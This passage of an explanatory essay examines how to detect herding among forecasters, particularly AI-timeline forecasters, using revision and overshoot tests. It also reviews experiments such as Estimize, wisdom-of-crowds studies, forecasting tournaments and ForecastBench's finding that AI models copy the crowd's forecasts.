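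Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, proved that the test can find herding among people who have never seen each other's forecasts. The cause is noise, by which he means any part of a forecast that makes it less accurate, such as a slip or a badly chosen model. Suppose that half of the variance in people's distance from the consensus is noise. Then, on average, two years of Carla's four-year gap are noise. When she next works out a forecast, the old noise is gone and the new noise is as likely to push her one way as the other. Her expected revision is therefore two years towards the consensus, even if she doesn't know the consensus. Students who do unusually well in one exam tend to do less well in the next for the same reason.

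The test also goes wrong if it uses a consensus that the forecaster hadn't seen. A new consensus reflects whatever other forecasters have just learned. If Carla hears the same news a week later, she will move towards their forecasts without having looked at them. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt studied monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, with the longest series running from the mid-1990s to 2024. When they used the consensus from the same month as the forecaster's earlier forecast, the revision test found herding in almost nine cases out of ten. With a consensus several months older, it found herding in fewer than half.

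Using an old consensus is cautious, but it can miss herding by forecasters who know what their colleagues currently think. The problem is worse for AI forecasts because forecasters publish irregularly and share drafts with each other. A tester would need to know what a forecaster had read by the day she settled on a prediction, which may be weeks before she published it.

### Counting overshoots

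*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced a test that uses outcomes and is much less likely to give a wrong result when forecasters share evidence. It relies on the fact that a forecaster's honest median should be too high half the time and too low half the time.

Suppose Carla's model gives 2036. After giving the consensus of 2030 the weight it deserves, she thinks the milestone is as likely to come before 2034 as after it. If she publishes 2034, her date has a 50 percent chance of being too late. If she herds and publishes 2032, her date will be too late only if the milestone comes before 2032, which has a 31 percent chance, assuming a bell-shaped distribution and a typical error of four years. Likewise, if a forecaster whose honest date is earlier than the consensus moves it two years later to fit in, his date has only a 31 percent chance of being too early.

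The tester therefore sorts the forecasts into those above and those below the consensus that was available when each came out. A forecast overshoots if it is higher than the outcome and undershoots if it is lower. The test statistic is

*S* = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that overshoot + share of below-consensus forecasts that undershoot).

*S* is about one half when forecasts are honest, lower when forecasters herd, and higher when they anti-herd. Sensible learning from others doesn't change *S*, because Carla's honest date of 2034 already includes the weight she gives to their views. *S* can therefore detect herding in the narrow sense, which a comparison of spread and error cannot.

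Here is a worked case with 100 forecasts, each about a different question. Sixty were above the consensus and 21 of those overshot, which is 35 percent. Forty were below it and 16 of those undershot, which is 40 percent. So

*S* = ½ × (0.35 + 0.40) = 0.375.

To see whether chance could explain this, suppose that all the forecasts were honest. Each share then behaves like the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses, with a variance of ¼ divided by the number of tosses. Halving the sum of the two shares divides its variance by four, so the standard error of *S* is

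√[(1/16) × (1/60 + 1/40)] = 0.051.

*S* is 0.375, which is 0.125, or about 2.4 standard errors, below one half. Honest forecasters would produce a result this far from one half, in either direction, about 1.4 percent of the time. If their typical error was four years, this *S* would correspond to moving every date about 1.3 years towards the consensus.

This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that the 60 forecasts came from six questions with ten forecasters each, that the 40 came from four other questions, and that forecasters on the same question always erred in the same direction. There would then be only ten separate outcomes. The standard error would be

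√[(1/16) × (1/6 + 1/4)] = 0.16,

and an *S* of 0.375 would be unremarkable.

Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *A Note on Forecasting Emerging Market Exchange Rates*, say that shared shocks make it harder for the test to find herding or anti-herding, which would make the test conservative. That is true when each question has forecasters on both sides of the consensus in similar proportions, because a shock that makes one side overshoot stops the other side from undershooting. It isn't true when nearly everyone is on the same side, as happens after big news. After METR's November report, for example, most of the people who revised their AI timelines moved to dates earlier than the old consensus.

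The test also excludes forecasts that equal the consensus, because they are neither above nor below it. If the consensus is 2030, the test drops a forecaster who repeats it exactly but includes one who believes 2034 and publishes 2031. Many people give AI timelines in whole years, which makes exact matches more likely, so a tester could easily discard the strongest cases of herding and then report finding none.

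Bernhardt and colleagues found that earnings analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts tended to go too far beyond the consensus in the direction of their private information. Guedj and Bouchaud also studied earnings forecasts and saw herding. Both patterns can exist at once. Suppose forecasts of a date are one year apart and five years from the truth, and the forecasters' private information would justify a spread of only eight months. The spread is small compared with the error but still larger than the information justifies.

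Evidence from share prices, however, points towards herding. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new buy or sell recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer, as one would expect if investors thought that analysts often followed one another. No comparable evidence exists for AI timelines, since no market price depends directly on one person's forecast.

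### When noise looks like anti-herding

Pierdzioch and colleagues calculated *S* for 4,765 forecasts of 18 emerging-market currencies and got 0.676, with a 95 percent range of 0.661 to 0.690. *S* was above one half for every currency. They concluded that the forecasters were anti-herding, possibly to stand out from competitors.

Noise could give the same result. Suppose Ben's evidence supports 2030, which is also the consensus, but a mistake in his spreadsheet makes him publish 2033. The mistake puts him above the consensus and, with a typical forecast error of four years, raises the chance that his date is too late from 50 to 77 percent. Ben isn't trying to stand out, but a group of forecasters like him would have an *S* well above one half.

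Clements proved this for a version of the test that fits a line to forecast errors. Noise therefore makes the revision test point to herding and the error test point to anti-herding. The table shows the result each test tends to give in four simple cases.

| What is really happening | Revision test | Error test or *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters use shared and private evidence correctly | No herding | No herding |
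| Forecasts contain noise | Herding | Anti-herding |
| The tester uses a consensus that forecasters hadn't seen | Herding | Anti-herding |
| Forecasters herd | Herding | Herding |

An *S* below one half is better evidence than an *S* above it, because noise or an unseen consensus would have pushed *S* up. An *S* close to one half could mean that the forecasts are honest or that herding and noise have cancelled out.

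Clements found the pattern in the second row when he applied the tests to American forecasts of inflation and economic growth. The revision test classed around 60 percent of inflation forecasters as herding, and the error test classed about half as anti-herding. Taken at face value, these results mean that many forecasters were doing both. A third test, which he had shown to be unaffected by ordinary noise, rarely found either. He concluded that the forecasters differed mostly because of noise or imperfect information about the state of the economy, and that the evidence for herding or anti-herding was weak.

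This casts doubt on much of the earlier research. Of the 20 studies that Clements lists, seven reported herding, ten reported anti-herding or deliberately extreme forecasts, and three reported both or neither. Economic forecasters may have behaved that differently across settings, but the choice of test probably explains some of the disagreement.

Allayioti and Garratt's results fit the same pattern. *S* was above one half for about 77 percent of their currency forecasters, but the results of the revision test leaned towards herding, and the error test showed neither herding nor anti-herding in about half of cases. Allayioti and Garratt think the evidence as a whole leans towards anti-herding, which would make sense for bank strategists who want clients to notice them. However, they attribute most of the differences between forecasters to varied opinions and noise.

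The forecasts were very noisy. For every currency, at least 98 percent of the forecasters predicted the rate one month ahead less accurately than they would have by assuming it would not change. With forecasts that poor, *S* would probably be above one half even if nobody was trying to stand out.

### The record of resolved AI forecasts

Nobody can calculate *S* for long AI timelines yet because their outcomes are unknown, but some shorter forecasts have resolved. The largest convenient set comes from a survey in which the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

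| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified score (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld score (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
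| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median was too low on five of the seven questions, though it was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Seven coin tosses would produce at least five heads 23 percent of the time, so the direction of these errors is weak evidence by itself. The respondents were also unusual, since half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, they forecast only about half of the actual revenue.

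The revenue question shows how a group can make the same mistake without copying one another. The survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given $21.8 billion, so the outdated number accounts for about 40 percent of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple, as in the past.

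Some respondents underestimated scores on Cybench because they expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others did so because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents correctly expected companies to train their models heavily for the test, but they overestimated scores because they assumed that results would soon approach the maximum.

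Forecasts for 2026 have underestimated progress by much more. Todd reviewed his own forecasts and those of LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In August 2025 he estimated that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but the score was already 53 percent a year before that date.

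Most of the panel expected AI models to reach a METR time horizon of three hours, at an 80 percent success rate, by the end of 2026. The models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

The widest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

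Todd attributes his errors to two causes that probably affected other forecasters too. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so a score that doubled from 2 to 4 percent may later double from 10 to 20 percent in the same time, rather than rise only to 12.

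Some AI forecasts have been about right or too high. *AI 2027* described somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, although the scenario's revenue figure was too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists had forecast 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores most consistently, and questions about those scores also resolve fastest, so a test of AI forecasts will tend to include many of them.

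### Why the overshoot test goes blind

Suppose 100 people forecast an AI model's score and all of them are too low. Sixty were above the consensus and none of those overshot. Forty were below it and all of those undershot. Then

*S* = ½ × (0/60 + 40/40) = ½.

The result would be exactly one half whether the forecasters had worked alone, copied one another or exaggerated their differences. It would also be one half if every forecast had been too high. *S* is robust to general optimism or pessimism because the two shares move in opposite directions and cancel out, but if the shared error is large enough, *S* can't detect herding or exaggeration.

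The test weakens well before that point. In the next table, every forecaster herds by the same amount, moving half a typical error towards the consensus. Only their shared pessimism changes. (The typical error here is the uncertainty that remains after setting the shared pessimism aside.)

| Shared pessimism | Above consensus and overshot | Below consensus and undershot | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% | 0.31 |
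| One typical error | 7% | 69% | 0.38 |
| Two typical errors | 0.6% | 93% | 0.47 |
| Three typical errors | 0.02% | 99% | 0.50 |

A tester who publishes only the last column could wrongly report the bottom row as evidence of honest forecasts. Publishing the two shares separately avoids this mistake, because shares of 50 and 50 percent suggest honest forecasts, while shares of 0 and 100 percent show only that everyone was wrong in the same direction.

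Fitting a line to the errors doesn't solve the problem if all the forecasts concern one question, because the outcome is then the same for every forecast. A forecast that is one point higher is one point further above the consensus, and its error (the outcome minus the forecast) is one point lower. The line therefore has a slope of exactly −1 whatever the forecasters did, and under the test, that slope would indicate extreme anti-herding.

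A test of long timelines for herding is biased if it uses only the dates that have already passed. A forecast of general AI for 2025 can be scored as too early, while a forecast of 2040 remains open. The dates that have passed were all too early, and most were also earlier than the consensus. Using only those dates would make forecasters look like strong anti-herders because nobody can score the later dates yet.

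A useful test would need many short questions, with some outcomes above the forecasts and some below. Even with no shared pessimism, the test would need about 400 forecasts with independent outcomes for an *S* of 0.45 to be two standard errors below one half. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents but only seven numerical questions, and several of those depended on the same new AI models. Yearly or quarterly questions about incident counts could add outcomes that depend less on benchmark progress, but few people have published forecasts of incident counts.

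Until more questions resolve, only tests that need no outcomes can be used on long-timeline forecasts, and they reveal little. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder were about two and a half years apart in December 2025, two years apart in April 2026 and just over two in August. Over that period, both men moved their dates earlier by at least about two years. The gap hardly narrowed while they were responding to much the same evidence, which counts slightly against the idea that either was drifting towards the other. But two people who share a model and publish together are far too small a sample to draw conclusions from, and they could have influenced each other before December 2025.

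## Running experiments that hide or show earlier forecasts

Researchers who use statistical tests have to guess what forecasters would have published without seeing one another's numbers. They can instead measure this with an experiment, by showing earlier forecasts to some people and hiding them from others. Researchers have run such experiments on company earnings and general-knowledge questions, but hardly any on AI timelines.

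### What random assignment adds

A researcher could toss a coin for each of 200 people who are about to forecast when AI will reach a milestone, and show the consensus forecast of 2030 only to those who get heads. The two groups will contain similar shares of optimists, experts and people who have read the latest METR report, and both can hear about any surprising AI model released that week. If the groups' forecasts differ by more than chance would explain, the difference came from seeing the consensus.

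Published forecasts can't show whether seeing earlier forecasts changes later ones, because people choose what to read. Someone who checks the consensus may be more careful than someone who doesn't, or may have fewer ideas of her own, and either difference could affect her forecast.

Researchers can learn more by asking each person twice, before and after showing the earlier forecast. The weight that someone gives to the shown forecast is

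weight = revision / gap,

where the gap is the distance between her first answer and the forecast she saw. If she forecasts 2040, sees 2030 and revises to 2036, she has moved four years out of a possible ten, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of zero means that she ignored the forecast, and a weight of one means that she adopted it.

An experiment that shows people an earlier forecast needs a control group that doesn't see it, because people also change their minds for other reasons. Suppose people first forecast 2040, then see a forecast of 2030 and revise their answer to 2036. If the control group also moves from 2040 to 2039 when asked again, the shown forecast accounts for only three of the four years. Its weight is then 0.3, because it moved people three years across a ten-year gap.

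The weight measures influence, which may or may not be herding. A weight of 0.4 is too high if the shown forecast was a wild guess and too low if it came from people who knew much more than the participant. Judging whether a weight is too high or too low requires knowing the outcomes, so the most informative experiments have used questions whose answers are already known or soon will be.

### Hiding forecasts on Estimize

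The most thorough test of real forecasters took place on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Da and Huang began with 38,115 forecasts made by 2,516 users between March 2012 and March 2015, covering 2,147 earnings announcements. The site recorded page views, so they knew which users had spent more than five seconds on the page listing other people's forecasts. For a typical announcement, users had looked at that page before making about 36 percent of the forecasts.

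Users who had looked at earlier forecasts were about 0.7 cents per share closer to the true earnings than others who forecast the same announcement. The advantage shrank to 0.3 cents when Da and Huang compared each user's forecasts with the same user's forecasts on other occasions, so much of it probably reflected differences between the users who looked and those who didn't.

The average forecast, however, was worse when more people had looked at earlier forecasts. Da and Huang's estimates imply that its error was 3.8 cents larger if everyone had looked than if nobody had, a large difference on a site where the median error was 3 cents. They also averaged the forecasts of those who had looked and those who had not separately for each announcement, and the average of those who had not looked was more accurate 59 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat favored the group that had not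 looked, because it was usually larger and averages of more forecasts tend to be more accurate.

Individuals can improve while their average gets worse because

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their own average. Suppose Asha and Ben forecast a milestone that arrives in 2030. In one case they work alone, and in the other they first see a forecast of 2034 and move halfway towards it.

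| | Asha | Ben | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2026 | 2036 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| After seeing 2034 | 2030 | 2035 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Both forecasters are closer to the truth after seeing the 2034 forecast. But their errors no longer cancel out, so their average goes from one year too late to two and a half years too late.

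In 2015, Da and Huang arranged for Estimize to run an experiment. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people until they had made their own. People making these "blind" forecasts could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from a user who could see everything, which gave them 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

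The forecasts of users who could see everything were about 11 percent closer together than the blind forecasts. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, by about 0.2 cents, but their average was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang put the chance of getting that result by luck at less than 1 in 10,000. If each announcement is treated as a coin toss, the chance of at least 62 heads in 103 is about 2 percent, which is still reasonable evidence but much weaker.

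A pilot with 13 of these companies compared the same users before and after they saw the other forecasts. The average of their blind forecasts was more accurate than the average afterward for 10 companies and less accurate for 2, with 1 tie. Users gave the consensus a weight of about 0.53, but Da and Huang based that figure on only 104 of the pilot's 508 forecasts, so it may mainly describe the users who chose to revise.

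In the pilot, the blind average was more accurate for ten of the 13 companies and less accurate for two, but this count makes hiding forecasts look better than it was. Nine of the ten wins were by half a cent or less, while for one company, the drug maker Gilead, the blind average was worse by 2.9 cents. The ten wins add up to 3.2 cents, and so do the two losses, so the average error over the 13 companies was practically the same whether or not people saw each other's forecasts.

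Some users affected the crowd more than others. Da and Huang measured influence partly with Google's formula for ranking web pages, counting how often other users had viewed a person's forecasts and giving more weight to views by influential users. A user's past accuracy did not affect this score. Da and Huang write in their introduction that influential users were no more accurate than others, but later describe them as more accurate. Users relied more on the consensus when many influential users had already contributed to it. When influential users raised their forecasts on days when the company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to be less accurate, probably because later users had adopted their mistake.

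Estimize began hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (Greenbaum, 2019) quotes the company's blog as saying it was "floored by the results". Estimize's consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 57 percent of the time before the experiment and 64 percent in the year after the change. The comparison was not randomized, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Among companies with more than 30 forecasts, the rate rose from 62 to 67 percent, which could be due to chance.

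### When seeing other answers does less harm

Experiments with general-knowledge questions have produced more varied results. In the largest, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (2019), Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions from 1,707 people. They randomly assigned each person to see no other answers, the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people. The table shows the percentage of people working alone who did worse than each crowd on a typical question.

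| What people saw before answering | Questions with numerical answers | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 60% |
| Three most recent answers | 69% | 60% |
| Three most confident answers | 67% | 59% |
| The crowd's answer so far | 63% | 57% |

Only showing people the crowd's answer clearly reduced accuracy, and it did so modestly. On numerical questions, whether it reduced accuracy at all depends on the measure used. The crowd's average error was 22 percent of the true value when people saw nothing and 19 percent when they saw the running median. Seeing a sensible number may have prevented some very large mistakes while making many ordinary answers slightly worse.

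Most of the damage came from poor early answers. The first three people to answer each question saw no earlier answers, so the quality of theirs was largely luck. When those answers were poor, groups that saw the running consensus did not recover, while groups that saw individual answers did. This may be because three individual answers show people how much others disagree, which a single median does not, and because new answers soon replace a bad one.

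In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues let people reconsider their estimates of geographical facts and crime statistics after seeing other people's answers. According to Simoiu and colleagues' summary, the estimates drew closer together but the group did not become more accurate, and the truth was more often near the edge of the group's range. A reader might have mistaken the growing agreement for greater accuracy.

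Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied 34 groups of 40 people. Most people first answered alone, then revised their answers after seeing some of the others'. The group's average became more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When a few people were at the centre of the network, the result depended on whether those few happened to be right.

If everyone has equal influence and moves by the same proportion, the average forecast doesn't change. It improves only if people who are wrong move further than people who are right. Suppose Asha forecasts 2030, Ben forecasts 2040, and the milestone arrives in 2030. If each moves two years towards the other, their average is still 2035. If Asha stays put and Ben moves four years, it falls to 2033. For that to happen, Ben needs some sense that he knows less than Asha. People often have that sense about trivia.

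It also matters whether people commit to an answer before seeing what others chose. In Frey and van de Rijt's 2021 experiments, people took turns choosing between two answers, without committing to one beforehand. Seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate but made the majority wrong more often, much as on Estimize. In larger online groups, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

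AI timelines resemble the cases where seeing earlier estimates does harm more than those where it helps. Forecasters usually publish in sequence, they can see a current median on sites such as Metaculus, and a few people and organisations have much more influence than the rest. The questions are hard, and nobody can be sure which forecasters know less. Simoiu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which seeing the best guess so far helped a crowd estimate the number of sweets in a jar, but AI forecasters can't be shown the best forecast so far because no one knows which it is.

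The history of a single consensus also supports only limited conclusions. In an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, more than 14,000 people downloaded unfamiliar songs, some after seeing what others had downloaded. Stronger social influence made a song's success less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The consensus among AI forecasters might likewise have settled on a different date if different people had published first. A researcher could test this by showing separate groups of new forecasters different early forecasts and checking whether the groups' medians stayed apart.

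### How far people moved on AI questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament exposed forecasters to one another far more than a survey does. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast long-term dangers, including AI, and worked in teams that shared their reasoning. Organisers gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports on a tournament question about when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38 percent during the tournament, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35 percent. The superforecasters ended at 2060 and the AI experts at 2046.

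The rise among AI experts means very little, because only nine of them answered. If nine dates ran evenly from 2030 to 2062, one person moving from 2062 to 2080 would raise the standard deviation by 38 percent. The fall among more than 30 superforecasters is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. The superforecasters shared evidence as well as opinions, and no control group kept forecasting without the discussions. Outside forecasts had also influenced them from the start, since teams cited Cotra's 2020 report and other forecasts' recent shift toward earlier dates.

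*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views on the risks themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so neither group's record gave the other a reason to defer to it.

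*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intensive follow-up in 2023, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

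In percentage points, the worried group closed about a fifth of the gap and the sceptics closed almost none of it. But percentage points make any change to a probability near zero look tiny. Forecasters often compare such probabilities by the logarithm of their odds, which counts every doubling of the odds as the same distance. On that scale, the worried group closed about 5 percent of the gap and the sceptics about 3 percent, so neither group was much more stubborn than the other.

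Even these small weights may be too high. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A control group would have heard that news too. Participants did expect to be influenced in future, though. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than because they would want to conform.

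Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did use random assignment. He gave each AI expert one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements before and after. There was a slight trend towards more concern but no clear effect. Of the 111 experts who took part, only 87 continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Field also asked about agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" rather than about dates, so an expert might have moved their timeline from 2045 to 2040 without changing that answer.

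These results suggest that a few pages or even weeks of argument rarely bring people with opposed views of AI closer to agreement. They don't show that a published number has little influence on someone with no firm view, because the participants on both sides had already thought about AI risk, and Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen participants who disagreed.

### A missed opportunity in May 2026

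The forecasting panel LEAP asks many of the same people about AI month after month. It ran its eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares that wave's answers with those from the first, about nine months earlier.

In both waves, respondents forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

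The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Dividing revision by gap would be misleading here. The superforecasters moved 0.39 towards the experts' old position, which was only 0.36 away, so the weight would be 1.08, implying that they adopted the experts' view and then went past it. More likely, both groups responded to nine months of fast AI progress and the superforecasters had further to move. Because there was no group that could not see the experts' answers, those answers could account for anything from none to most of the change.

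One question in the same wave accidentally came closer to an experiment. Panellists forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which was already most of the increase that the typical expert or superforecaster had expected by the end of the year.

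Only panellists who answered after 8 May could have seen this result, so comparing their forecasts with the earlier ones would show how quickly panellists take in new evidence. Once a model has reached 3.1 hours, a forecast below that for the year's longest horizon can't be right. The share of later answers below 3.1 hours would therefore show how many panellists had missed the news.

The effect on other questions would be more interesting. Panellists also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate, and the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If panellists who answered that question late gave dates a year sooner than those who answered early, METR's result would be a plausible cause.

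However, people who answer surveys late may differ from people who answer promptly. An analyst could allow for this by comparing late and prompt answers from the same people in previous waves, and by checking a question that METR's result shouldn't affect. The sample of late answers would also be small, because the last four days made up less than a fifth of the survey period, though a rush before the deadline might enlarge it. The Forecasting Research Institute did not report a before-and-after comparison in its account of the wave.

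Even a clear result would measure the influence of a new measurement, which is shared evidence, and not of anyone's forecast. To measure the influence of forecasts, LEAP could randomly show half its panellists the previous wave's median and ask everyone to answer twice. A panel of about 264 people would be large enough to find an effect like the one on Estimize. Suppose that people start ten years from the median on average, and that their revisions vary with a standard deviation of eight years. With 132 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

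8 × √(2/132) ≈ 1 year.

Researchers usually design an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they are looking for, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 2.8 years, or a weight of 0.28, about half the weight in the Estimize pilot. Researchers could not tell whether hiding the median made long AI timelines more accurate until the outcomes were known. For questions about the end of the year, such as the one on time horizons, they could check accuracy within months.

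### Running the same AI forecaster twice

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, though the human forecasts it used were from 2024.

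AI forecasters are unusually good subjects for experiments because the same model can answer a question once with an earlier forecast in its instructions and once without, and it will not remember the first attempt. Once a human forecaster has seen the consensus, a researcher can't find out what she would have said that day without it. The model's answers vary a little by chance, so the researcher should run each version many times, which costs little.

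ForecastBench tests how well AI models forecast real events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and some versions of the test include the crowd's forecast in the question. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models copied the crowd's forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd's. It repeated the exact number on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the crowd's.

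A good forecaster should often agree with a good crowd, so resemblance alone would not prove copying. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) offers more convincing evidence by comparing 2,916 pairs of answers that ForecastBench's own models gave to the same questions with and without the crowd's forecast. The table shows the models' median scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50 percent scores 50.

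| Forecast submitted | Score |
|---|---|
| The models' answers without the crowd's forecast | 51.5 |
| The models' answers with the crowd's forecast | 68.1 |
| The crowd's forecast, unchanged | 70.9 |

Seeing the crowd's forecast made the models far more accurate, but they would have done slightly better on balance by copying it exactly. Dominus also checked 527 entries in the competition, some from much more elaborate systems. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were reliably less accurate than the crowd forecast they had been given, and none was reliably more accurate. The two that came closest to beating it were a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median.

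An AI model that scores barely above 50 by itself should give the crowd's forecast nearly all the weight, so this copying isn't herding in the narrow sense. But the model's forecast then adds almost nothing for a reader who already has the crowd's. Someone who saw a market at 36 percent and GPT-4.5 at 36.5 percent would have only one independent opinion. People are tempted to copy too. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36 percent was "about right".

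AI models might also make similar errors without seeing any forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some random variation.

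The correlation of 0.77 is probably a poor guide to how much bias the models share. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1. The outcome is the same for every model, so a surprise produces a similar error in all of them. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses and each says 50 percent, give or take an independent random deviation of about 10 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though they share no bias. A fairer test would calculate the same correlation for people answering the same questions, or measure how far each model departs from a much more accurate crowd. The models may well still share biases, since they learn from much of the same text.

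Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced people's forecasts. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and measured how far the community's forecasts moved towards those AI models would have made. After he allowed for movement towards the eventual outcome, the models' forecasts had a weight of 0.023, with a 95 percent range from −0.027 to 0.073. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is also weak evidence about influence today, because the later forecasts were from early 2023, when few people used AI to forecast, and Spiro estimated the AI forecasts with models that did not exist then.

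If many people start asking the same AI model, their agreement will become harder to interpret. A 2026 economic model of this problem adds a shared adviser to an information cascade. Some people have a private clue, while the others all receive the same clue from one AI, and nobody can tell who has which. A run of identical choices might therefore reflect many clues or one clue repeated.

When the AI is less accurate than people's own clues, wider use of it makes a wrong cascade more likely. When the AI is accurate enough, a user whose AI clue contradicts the crowd will say so, and everyone after that follows the AI, so the crowd is wrong exactly as often as the AI. Between these extremes, a slightly more accurate AI can make the crowd less accurate, because it changes when people stop relying on their own clues. People who know that others may be repeating an AI are partly protected, because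 they are more suspicious of a long run of agreement and rely on their own clues for longer.

A shared adviser may be most dangerous when people forecast AI progress. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5 percent, shortly before it did. A person who checked her timeline against an AI forecaster's would probably have been reassured to find that the two agreed.

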